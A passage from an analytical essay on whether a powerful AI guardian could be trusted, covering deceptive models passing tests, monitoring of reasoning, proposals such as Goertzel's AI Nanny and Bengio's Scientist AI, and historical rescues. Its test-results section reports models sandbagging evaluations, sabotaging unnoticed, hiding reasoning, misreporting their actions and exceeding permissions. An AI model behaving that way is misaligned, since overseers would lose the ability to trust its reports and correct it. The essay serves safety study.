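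If the tests are independent, the chance that the helper means well after n passes is 1/(1 + 0.98^n). Fifty passes raise it to about 73 per cent, which is still too low for a civilisation with a baseline risk of 20 per cent, even if good intentions were all that mattered. Reaching 95 per cent takes 146 passes.

But a pretender that can recognise every test will pass them all, so we learn nothing from its passing. The middle column of the table shows the results if half of all pretenders can recognise every test and the other half slip up as before.

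| Tests passed | No pretender recognises tests | Half of them recognise every test | All of them recognise every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 73% | 59% | 50% |
| 150 | 95% | 66% | 50% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

In the middle column, trust cannot rise above two-thirds, because pretenders that recognise tests pass every one. A developer who assumed the tests were independent would be almost certain that a helper meant well when it still had a one in three chance of being a pretender.

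In practice, trustworthy helpers also make mistakes, which makes passing even less informative. If they pass 99 per cent of the time instead of always, fifty passes in the simplest case raise trust only to about 62 per cent. A failure would also no longer prove that a helper was pretending.

### Does greater capability bring benevolence?

We could worry less about tests if very capable minds were bound to be good. One argument that they are assumes there are moral facts, much as there are mathematical ones. A superintelligence should be better than people at discovering them. If everyone who fully understands that an act is wrong is moved to avoid it, a superintelligence will behave well.

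A similar argument applies to civilisations. A civilisation that has lived with dangerous technology for a million years must have learned restraint, because a violent one would have destroyed itself.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the first argument. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any ultimate goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A planner that can find the best way to cure a disease could use the same skill to find the best way to count grains of sand.

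The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. The agent's mind might also be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about pain on any day except a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, a superintelligence that missed every moral fact might be a defective reasoner in some deep sense and still be able to defeat us.

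I think this is enough to refute the claim that capable minds must be good.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so it gives us little evidence about how likely such a system is to mean well. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that calculates pi than one that values human welfare, but he wrote that before developers trained AI on vast amounts of human writing.

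Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how that training has made some researchers more hopeful. In 2019, leading figures still debated whether AI could learn to understand human values, but today's models pick up a good deal of that understanding from text. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Still, a system could understand human values without sharing them, just as a good confidence trickster understands what his victims value.

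The argument about old civilisations has a different weakness, which is that a civilisation only has to avoid destroying itself to survive. It could do that under a singleton that crushes every rival, or by being peaceful at home and ruthless towards strangers. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to be more like us than an AI might be, with motives to do with injury, offspring and cooperation. But he also lists loyalty to one's own group, which wouldn't include humanity.

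### Hinton's AI mothers

If kindness doesn't come with capability, developers have to build it in. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that they give AI "maternal instincts". According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton thinks attempts to keep AI submissive will fail because systems much smarter than people will find ways round them. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said that AI will replace people if it doesn't parent them.

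An AI might remove its own caring instinct, but Hinton expects that most caring AIs wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Bostrom's point about agents keeping their goals supports him. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. But an AI that cared about people in a slightly wrong way would protect that flaw just as firmly.

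The word "most" is also a problem, because a small risk with each AI adds up to a large one when there are many AIs, as it does in a chain of handovers.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to the goal itself. She told CNN that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and she wants AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's former interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Their worry is serious because a baby can get its mother to feed it but has no say in where the family lives. Human mothers also usually want their children to become independent, and it is unclear whether people, the babies in Hinton's analogy, would ever become independent of the AI.

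Others doubt that the plan could work. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism TechCentral.ie recounts, argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Even if he is right, a machine might still reliably act as if it cared, which would be enough to keep people alive, but the comparison with mothers would be weaker. We expect a mother's care to last because we have seen it last in countless other mothers, and that isn't evidence about machines.

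Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build such a system. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he replied "Not really". Balogh reverses the proposal, arguing that an AI has to be a child and learn to care before it can be a mother. So in his experiment, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network in a tiny simulated world.

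In this world people get thirsty, and the child can bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned. If the child then has two steps left, it can give the person the poisoned water, carry on with its own task until it is too late to help safely, or replace the water, which is the only acceptable choice.

The child learns to judge how acceptable each action is for the other person, and a veto removes the unacceptable ones before the child's own reward counts. Balogh shows that reducing the value of harmful acts isn't enough. If care multiplies that value by one hundredth, a harmful act worth 1,000 to the child still counts as 10, which beats a harmless act worth 5. The veto rules out the harmful act however large its reward.

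Networks with this protection went through 486 episodes without causing any avoidable harm, even after further learning. Balogh also found that tests can understate a network's error. A mother network that learned only from what the child actually did seemed to have an error of about one in a million, but its error over every possible situation and action was between 13 and 27 per cent. Teaching it about actions the child hadn't chosen removed the discrepancy.

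Hinton is counting on the child choosing to keep its care, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would. The guarantee holds because the veto and the rule for updating the network stay protected. Balogh also didn't test a child more capable than its mother. A superintelligence might find a way to remove the protection, and the guarantee would then depend on whether it chose to.

### Where evidence from weaker systems stops applying

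Karnofsky uses Shakespeare's King Lear to describe a problem with testing AI. People can observe how a system behaves while they have power over it, but they need to know how it will behave when it has power over them. In the play, Lear gives up his throne after asking his daughters how much they love him. The two who flatter him get the kingdom, and they show their contempt once he has no power over them.

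Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015, American regulators found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the cheating because they could test cars on real roads and understand the device responsible. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world, and people still understand little of what goes on inside it.

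Even an AI with no hidden plan might behave well as an assistant but stop behaving well if it became a ruler, because its training never covered ruling.

The "lab mice" problem is that researchers have to study weaker systems than the ones they worry about, as if they had to develop human medicine by testing it only on mice. When Karnofsky wrote about it, hardly any AI deceived its supervisors in the way he feared. This has since changed. The agents in OpenAI's July test falsified records, and researchers also create "model organisms", models with a known flaw that they can study safely. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

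The last gap is between systems about as capable as us and systems far more capable. Karnofsky calls this the first contact problem, because preparing for such a advanced system would be like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. It might reason with concepts that people couldn't grasp even after centuries, or cooperate so well with other AIs that it would be hopeless to use one to supervise another. Methods that had worked until then could fail without anyone noticing. Karnofsky isn't confident either way about whether this will happen.

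### What recent tests have found

There is already evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training made this much rarer. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made them behave better, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

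The study used artificial situations, so we can't infer from it how often models would break rules in ordinary use. The researchers could detect a model's suspicions only when the model wrote them down.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and companies check it for signs of trouble. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

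Monitoring a model's reasoning has since become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that some of its reasoning isn't in ordinary language, though Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm.

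These results mostly show what Astra can do when people tell it to hide, not what it does unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol, drawing roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

When models become harder to monitor, a drop in flags becomes harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra also misbehaved 100 times but the monitor caught only 40, the flags would halve even though behaviour hadn't improved. This example is probably too pessimistic, because monitors can also look at what a model does, but a drop in flags alone can't show that behaviour has improved.

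OpenAI then shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

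OpenAI's tests worked as intended, and the company acted on the results. But the tests detected a model whose misbehaviour was visible, so they offer little reassurance about a model that hides it better.

OpenAI's next steps could also make its tests harder to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use training that rewards correct behaviour. If testers then catch the retrained model deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping well. Finding the root cause would help show which had happened, so OpenAI has a good reason to look for it before retraining.

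### What would tell us more?

Economists call an action a costly signal when it is worthwhile for a sincere party but not for a pretender. Such signals are hard to rely on with a very capable helper because a pretender could gain so much. If it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 by winning people's trust, it will give up anything worth up to 500 to win it. If it could gain control of the Earth, almost any sacrifice would be worthwhile.

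A better signal would reduce what a helper could gain by deceiving people. For instance, the helper could build defences that work against itself, or do its job using only machines that people can switch off. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its commitments one of its final goals and let others verify that it had done so. That would be extremely informative, but people would need a way to check the agent's goals and be sure it hadn't shown them fake ones.

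Inspecting a system's internal workings could provide that check. If an inspection detected 60 per cent of pretenders and never wrongly flagged a trustworthy helper, passing it would raise trust from 50 to about 71 per cent. It would take about 45 of the behavioural tests in the earlier example to raise trust as much. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, also on Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of achieving at least basic "mind-reading" at around 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away.

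He also warns that if developers retrain every system whose workings look dangerous, they may end up with systems whose workings look safe but aren't. He thinks it would be quite a bit harder for an AI to make its workings look safe than to behave deceptively. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping one method of inspection out of training and using it only as a final check.

If we know how developers made the helper, we can judge how much to trust it before any test. Suppose they had good evidence that their method produces a pretender only one time in ten. We would start out 90 per cent confident that the helper meant well, instead of 50, and we would stay that confident even if pretenders recognised every test. Model organisms could provide some of this evidence by showing which kinds of training produce hidden aims. But a rate measured in today's models might not hold for a superintelligence.

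Bostrom adds that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei thinks models that learn from human writing also inherit many humanlike motivations. That should make them less strange to us, but the motivations they inherit could include ambition and spite.

A helper's record is most useful when it includes occasions when the helper could have gained by betraying us. If a pretender would resist a real temptation only 20 per cent of the time, seeing the helper resist one raises our trust in it from 50 to 83 per cent, as much as about 80 ordinary tests would. Seeing it resist a second raises our trust to 96 per cent. But the helper has to believe the opportunity is real. If it sees through a staged temptation, the result is no more informative than that of any other test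 it recognises.

A patient helper that was only pretending to mean well might resist real temptations too. It would give up a prize of 10 today for a one in ten chance of 1,000 later, so we could learn almost nothing from its restraint over small prizes about what it would do with a large one. People could raise the stakes gradually and keep each prize small enough that they could survive losing it. But they can't test a helper this way by giving it the power to overrule them permanently, because they couldn't take that power back if it failed.

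## What happens to the weaker party once the danger has passed?

Suppose people were right that the helper meant well enough, and it got rid of the dangerous AI in time. To do this, it needed computers, money, access to private networks and permission to overrule anyone who tried to stop it. It still has all of these afterward, and the people who lent them may have no way to take them back.

The helper can keep its power without being ambitious. Somebody could always build another dangerous AI, so it will always have a reason to stay on guard. Meanwhile, people stop doing the work it does for them. After a generation, few of them may know how to run their own defences, and dismissing the helper could be more dangerous than keeping it. The arrangement is then permanent in practice, even if everybody first agreed it would be temporary.

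### Three rescues

Weaker states have often asked stronger ones for help. In April 1644, China's Ming dynasty lost Beijing to a rebel army under Li Zicheng, and the emperor killed himself. Wu Sangui, a Ming general, held a pass at the eastern end of the Great Wall, between the rebels and the Manchus, the dynasty's northern enemies. According to *Hearts and Minds*, an edX lecture on the period, Wu invited the Manchu regent Dorgon to help him drive Li out of Beijing and restore the Ming. A biographical article, *Wu San-kuei* (2022), adds that he promised Dorgon territory in return. But Dorgon had camped near the border because he wanted to conquer China. Caught between the two armies, Wu surrendered to the Manchus.

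Wu's soldiers went in front and took the worst of the fighting. Li fled, and in early June Dorgon entered Beijing, where he announced that the empire belonged to whoever possessed virtue. The Manchus set up their own dynasty, the Qing, which ruled until 1912. Wu became a prince and fought for them for nearly thirty years. He captured and executed the last claimant to the Ming throne, which he had asked the Manchus to save.

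Wu's motives are uncertain. In the conventional account, he turned to the Manchus in a rage because Li had seized his favourite concubine. Hsi (1975) reassesses that account in *Wu San-kuei in 1644* and notes that one writer who told the story admitted taking it from a poem. Whatever his motives, Wu had no other ally nearby and very little to bargain with.

He eventually tried to reverse the bargain. In 1673, when the Qing moved to end his semi-independent rule in the south-west, he rebelled and demanded that the Manchus leave. He and two other Chinese commanders had larger armies than the dynasty's own and had been receiving about a third of its tax revenue. They took the southern half of the country, but many Chinese officials sided with the Qing, and the revolt collapsed in 1681.

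The British East India Company, a trading company with its own army, gained power over Indian rulers more gradually. Under what it called a subsidiary alliance, the Company stationed troops in a ruler's lands and promised to defend him against his enemies. In return, he paid a subsidy or gave up productive territory. Awadh, in northern India, was the first major state to join, in 1765, according to ARY News. The Company got a stable frontier for its trade and had the rulers pay for its soldiers.

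SATHEE's *From Trade to Territory*, a chapter for Indian schools, says the East India Company began as a small trading company reluctant to acquire territory. But each alliance made the ruler less able to leave. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who signed in 1798, had to accept the Company's troops on his land and give up independent diplomacy. In 1801, the Company took about half of Awadh in place of the subsidy for its troops, which left Awadh's ruler with much less money to rebuild his own army. British officials called Residents advised the rulers, who increasingly had to obey.

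In *Empire of Influence*, the historian Callie Wilkinson describes these allies as "nominally independent, but practically subordinate". A review of the book in Asian Review of Books quotes her finding that the system was "difficult to justify as well as to implement" for the British. Still, the Company stayed, and it annexed the rest of Awadh in 1856. The British government took over from it two years later, and British rule lasted until 1947.

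Kuwait's rescue in 1991 went much better. Iraq had invaded in August 1990, and Kuwait's government fled to Saudi Arabia and asked for help to get the country back. That November, in Resolution 678, the United Nations Security Council authorised states working with the Kuwaiti government to use "all necessary means" if Iraq didn't withdraw. A coalition of more than 30 countries, led by the United States, drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February. The government returned, and most of the foreign troops went home within months.

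The United States had good reasons to leave Kuwait. It wanted to protect oil supplies and show that one state couldn't annex another, and a friendly, independent Kuwait served both aims. Kuwait also paid about $16 billion towards the cost of the war. An occupation would have angered the Arab members of the coalition, and Kuwait had a recognised government ready to take over. But even a helper that behaves well can leave the weaker party dependent on it. Kuwait still couldn't defend itself against Iraq alone, so in September 1991 it signed a defence agreement with the United States, whose forces went on using bases there for decades.

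### Where the comparison with AI fails

Three hand-picked cases can't establish how often helpers stay or leave, though they can show how each comes about. A defender of intervention could pick three cases in which the helper left. The cases do suggest that the outcome depends partly on whether the helper can get what it wants without ruling the weaker party, and whether anyone else is strong enough to oppose it if it stays.

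An AI could be safer than these helpers because developers have some influence over what it pursues, whereas nobody trained Dorgon or chose what he wanted. An AI also needn't want land, titles or a dynasty.

Other differences make AI more dangerous. The Manchus were a small minority who needed Chinese soldiers to conquer the south and Chinese officials to collect taxes. To win over scholars, they adopted Confucian values and recruited about 50 renowned ones to write the history of the Ming. An AI that had its own robots and did its own administration wouldn't need people's cooperation, so it would have much less reason to adapt to them.

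Wu could rebel because he still had an army. If a helper watched the whole world, nobody could raise an army in secret. Human empires also weaken as rulers die, heirs quarrel and money runs out. The Qing lasted 268 years after Dorgon entered Beijing. An AI could copy itself and keep the same goals indefinitely, so its rule might have no natural end.

### A nanny that is supposed to leave

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, tried to design a helper that would step down. His AI Nanny would keep the world safe while people worked out how to reach the "Singularity" in a good way. By this he means the point at which AI improves itself far beyond human intelligence. Besides its worldwide surveillance and its robots, the nanny would have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and people's homes. It would have these built-in goals:

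- avoid changing its own goals
- avoid raising its own intelligence rapidly
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do the rest
- avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance
- stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misreading its goals

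Goertzel defends the idea of a nanny by comparing it with other difficult options. He thinks that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people won't be able to watch everyone who might do this. He expects a nanny to be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stays friendly as it improves itself, and he doesn't want a permanent ban on new technology. He compares the nanny to government and finds both odious but necessary.

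The nanny would hand over to another AI rather than back to people, which adds another handover that could go wrong. Handing over also conflicts with the nanny's other goals, because a more intelligent AI is an obvious threat to its ability to carry them out. It would therefore have reason to block the research needed to build its replacement. If it made an exception for that research, it would have to decide which projects were safe and when the replacement was ready, and a cautious nanny could keep finding reasons to wait.

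Goertzel proposes the AI nanny as a temporary guardian, but suggests that if the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, people could launch it again for another couple of centuries. His paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

A 200-year term also gives the nanny a long time to go wrong. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing irreparably, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of completing its term safely. For a 98 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000.

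Critics asked Goertzel why the nanny wouldn't become a dictator. He replied that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. He thinks arguments that AI will seek power apply mainly to systems competing with rivals of similar strength. But Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals doesn't depend on rivals. A nanny with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to stop people from correcting it, especially since its makers would have told it to avoid changing its goals.

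Goertzel admits that nobody could state the goals precisely enough to rule this out. The instruction to stay open-minded is meant to help, but he accepts that the nanny could misread it too. He also raises the possibility, answering it only with "Oops," that somebody will spot a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it is too late to undo it.

### Too weak to protect or too strong to control

Goertzel wants the nanny to be as far above people as people are above apes, a gap he calls not too dramatic. But apes have no control over what people do to them. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve.

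This dilemma applies to guardians in general. Suppose a guardian has to be more capable than the dangerous AI it fights, and people can control systems only up to a certain level of capability. Once somebody can build a dangerous AI above that level, any guardian strong enough to match it will also be beyond people's control.

The guardian might not need to be more capable, though. It could have far more computers than its opponent, as in the contests between AI systems discussed earlier. It could also act before the dangerous AI exists. Catching researchers who are building a superintelligence takes much less ability than defeating one, because the opponents are still human. Or the guardian's abilities could be ones that don't let it escape control.

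Turchin worked out a version of the nanny that acts early and has limited abilities. He starts from the apparent contradiction that people need powerful AI to prevent dangerous AI and other disasters, but can't safely build it. He tries to get round this by leaving out general intelligence. A narrow AI would get its strength from huge amounts of data and the resources of the organisation using it. It might break codes, recognise faces or find hidden connections between people, while its human operators decided what to do.

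In Turchin's scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. He points to the British machines that helped break Germany's Enigma code in the Second World War. Their makers could tell they were ahead because the Germans didn't switch to harder codes. The superpower then takes control of the world, installs an "AI police" in every research centre that might produce dangerous AI, and either bans advanced research or lets it proceed slowly along a safe path.

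Turchin doesn't recommend this. It would mean starting a war against the whole world, and a government that overestimated its lead could cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent. He thinks the lead might last no more than a year, which would pressure the government to act before it was sure. He would much prefer that countries create a UN committee on global risks, although he thinks the committee would still need an AI police.

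A narrow AI police should be easier to control than Goertzel's nanny, but nobody could control the people who ran it. Turchin worries that corrupt officials would use it for themselves, and that it would monitor everything except activity at its own centre. Narrow AI also seems less likely to be strong enough than it did when Turchin was writing, around 2018, when narrow AI was advancing and general AI lagged behind. The leading systems of 2026 are general, and agents like those that attacked Hugging Face can invent tactics that a system built to recognise known patterns might miss.

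### Could an AI without goals be the guardian?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that lacks agency rather than general intelligence. His Scientist AI centres on a Predictor, which estimates the likelihood of events and the consequences of actions but is meant to have no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it to guard against harm from other AI systems. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and a filter would block the patch if that chance was too high. Developers could also use the Predictor to check for dangerous behaviour while training the agent.

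*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a Predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. Training should bring its answers close to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign, given the evidence. That evidence includes context for each statement, so the Predictor can learn that someone made a claim without concluding that the claim is true. To cause serious harm despite the filter, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare when training starts and that training does not directly reward them. The proof holds only under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous Predictors are.

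There is another reason to want a guardian that doesn't imitate people. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives from the text they learn from, which could explain why some break safety rules to protect other AIs. An AI police force with that habit would be worse than none, because it might protect the AIs it was meant to stop.

A filter that judges one action at a time can let a large risk build up. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that takes a million actions a year, each just under the limit, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that year. To keep the yearly risk near 1 per cent, the limit would have to be about one in 100 million, and the Predictor would have to estimate probabilities that small accurately.

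Bengio and his colleagues don't claim that the filter makes an agent completely safe, particularly if the agent hides what it is doing. They think stronger guarantees would need limits on how developers build the agent itself. They suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached. That would restore some of the agency that the design left out. The 2026 guarantees also don't prevent someone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

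Scientist AI also can't protect the world from developers who refuse to install it. In Turchin and colleagues' terms, it is a local solution. Somebody has to force those developers to use it. If an AI agent does that, people have to control it. If people do it themselves, they may be too slow, and they could also use the Predictor to work out how to stay in power.

So the design doesn't escape the dilemma, but it may make the problem easier. Human officials with a very good adviser grow old, disagree with one another and depend on other people to carry out their orders, so the rest of us have some chance of removing them. A superintelligent agent would be much harder to remove.

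### Rule that never ends

A guardian that can stop every dangerous AI can probably also stop every rival, so it would be a singleton or serve one. A reasonable case for a singleton is that it would end the race to build ever more powerful systems and could prevent wars. Goertzel similarly accepts government because he suspects the world would be much worse without it.

But people can usually change a government, or at least outlive it. Bostrom has described a global totalitarian government as an existential risk because humanity might never recover its prospects, even though people would still be alive. The danger doesn't depend on cruel rulers. If people in 1700 had built a guardian to protect property as the law then defined it, the guardian would have protected slavery, and nobody could have abolished slavery later. People today are probably wrong about something equally important without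 knowing what it is.

It matters how much the guardian makes permanent, as well as how long it rules. Some things arguably should be permanent, and almost nobody would object to a guardian that made it impossible ever to release an engineered plague. That ban would leave people free to change nearly everything else about how they live, while a guardian with authority over all technology could settle most questions about the future.

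The guardian might also save people by means they find unacceptable. The Manchus ended Li Zicheng's rebellion, but in the first years of Qing rule they also ordered Chinese men to shave the front of their heads and braid the rest of their hair, on pain of beheading. Many believed this violated their duty to their parents, who had given them their bodies. Resistance to the conquest was savage in places, and as many as 100,000 people may have died at the town of Jiangyin.

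An AI guardian could do something comparable, such as locking up researchers who had broken no law, reading everyone's private messages, or killing a thousand people to stop one laboratory. Goertzel's nanny would avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, but that would do little to protect a minority the majority is willing to sacrifice. The nanny would also have to guess what people would think of a plan it hadn't told them about. And if it controlled what people read for long enough, it could change their views until they approved.

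People could decide in advance to refuse some kinds of help, even if this made a catastrophe more likely. Somebody who thinks extinction is worse than any rescue will find that reckless, but a civilisation that sets no limits has to accept whatever the helper thinks necessary. Stating limits is effective only while the civilisation still has something the helper needs.

### Safeguards against dependence

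The simplest safeguard is a narrow mandate. "Stop any training run above this size" is easier to check than "keep humanity safe", and gives the guardian fewer excuses to expand its role. Resolution 678 helped in Kuwait because it named a particular country and invasion. But it also authorised states to restore peace and security in the area, and in 2003 the American and British governments cited it to justify invading Iraq. A mandate can also be too narrow. If developers found a way to build dangerous systems with small training runs, the guardian would have to ignore them or exceed its orders.

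A fixed term works only if somebody can enforce the end of it, and Goertzel's nanny would have to enforce the end of its own term. It would be safer for the guardian's power to run out unless people renewed it. For example, its computers could need a new key every month, with people in several countries each holding part of the key. Then the guardian couldn't stay in power merely because nobody could agree how to remove it. However, it might learn to steal the keys or manipulate the people who held them, and a hostile AI would know to attack around the monthly renewal.

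Several independent helpers could restrain one another, much as the members of the 1991 coalition did. The Nizam lost that option in 1798, when his treaty with the Company made him dismiss the French-led troops he might have used as a counterweight. Suppose three AI guardians each have a 90 per cent chance of supporting an emergency action that people need, and a 10 per cent chance of supporting a harmful one. The results depend on how many must agree.

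| Who must agree | Needed action goes ahead | Harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single guardian on its own | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three guardians to approve an action prevents more harmful actions and blocks fewer necessary ones than relying on a single guardian. Requiring all three almost eliminates harmful actions but blocks more than a quarter of the necessary ones. These figures assume that the guardians make mistakes independently and don't conspire. Three systems from one laboratory would be much less useful, and even three well-designed ones might decide to share power among themselves.

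People also need to keep the skills to manage without a guardian. If a society lost 5 per cent of its remaining ability to run its own defences every year, it would have about 60 per cent left after 10 years, 8 per cent after 50 and almost none by the end of Goertzel's 200 years. People could practise by switching the guardian off in one region at a time and running the essential services themselves. Such drills would be expensive and sometimes dangerous, so there would always be pressure to cancel them.

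The abilities that let people get rid of a bad guardian can also let them bring back the danger. Wu's armies allowed him to challenge the Qing, which started eight years of civil war. If people keep the ability to build advanced AI in case the guardian fails, one group may use it to build the system the guardian was meant to prevent.

People would be safer if they kept the ability to shut machines down. Engineers don't need to be able to build a superintelligence to stop a guardian if they can cut the power to its data centre by hand. They would have to control the switches themselves, with no robot or network able to override them. People would also need some way to stop dangerous AI once the guardian was off, such as a ban that governments could enforce with human inspectors.

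## Could another civilisation help, and would it be wise to ask or listen?

Almost every helper considered so far would be built by people, perhaps with methods that had already failed them. An extraterrestrial civilisation might have solved the control problem long ago. People could try to reach one by sending messages (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI) or listen for its signals (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI).

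### A call for help by radio

One proposal, posted on an internet forum, assumes that a hostile AI will very probably kill everybody soon, and suggests beaming powerful radio messages at the stars to explain this and ask for help. The messages could be in Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960 and designed for listeners to learn from scratch, starting with arithmetic. The reasoning is that a kind civilisation might arrive in time, while a hostile one would make little difference because people were going to die anyway. This is the nothing-to-lose argument again, so it works only if the baseline risk is close to 1 and no fate is worse than extinction.

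The plan's main attraction is that a small group could carry it out within months, without government help. The author estimated from the running costs of the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico that renting its giant radio telescope for a year would cost about $8 million. But that telescope collapsed in December 2020, when its instrument platform fell into the dish. NASA's Deep Space Network also has large transmitters, but NASA needs them to communicate with spacecraft, and a group that wanted to use them would need government help.

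The author also thinks a call for help would show consent. A civilisation that had found Earth might have a rule against interfering with less advanced worlds, and a request might persuade it to make an exception. However, a few people with a transmitter have no right to consent on behalf of eight billion others, and a civilisation that waited for permission would presumably care who gave it.

Critics replied that any civilisation close enough and advanced enough to help must already know about us. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) points out that radio and television signals have leaked into space for about a century, so a civilisation within 100 light years could have picked up the earliest ones. But these signals are faint, and a focused beam is much easier to detect. Old broadcasts also contain no news of advanced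 AI. The first reports of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, won't reach even the nearest star until early 2027.

### How long would help take?

Nothing travels faster than light, so help from a star d light years away can't arrive until at least 2d years after the call. Ships would take longer than a radio reply. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a fusion rocket might reach 80 per cent of light speed. The table doesn't include the time the helper needs to prepare or the time its ships need to speed up and slow down.

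| Distance of the helper | Radio reply | Ship at 80% of light speed | Ship at 50% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 light years (nearest star) | 8.5 years | 9.5 years | 12.7 years |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 22.5 years | 30 years |
| 50 light years | 100 years | 112.5 years | 150 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 2,250 years | 3,000 years |

If people have twenty years left, only a helper within 10 light years can save them. That region contains seven known star systems, not counting brown dwarfs. Even if one system in a hundred had a willing and able helper, which seems very generous, the chance that at least one of the seven did would be about 7 per cent.

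Nate Soares guesses in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* that the nearest alien civilisation is more than 100 million light years away. He expects many civilisations to spread at a good fraction of light speed and use up the stars they reach. Intelligent life might have evolved on Earth about 100 million years earlier without the dinosaurs, so if expanding civilisations were common within 100 million light years, one of them would probably have arrived before people evolved. His guess depends on aliens wanting to expand, but if it is right, a call sent today will get no answer for more than 200 million years.

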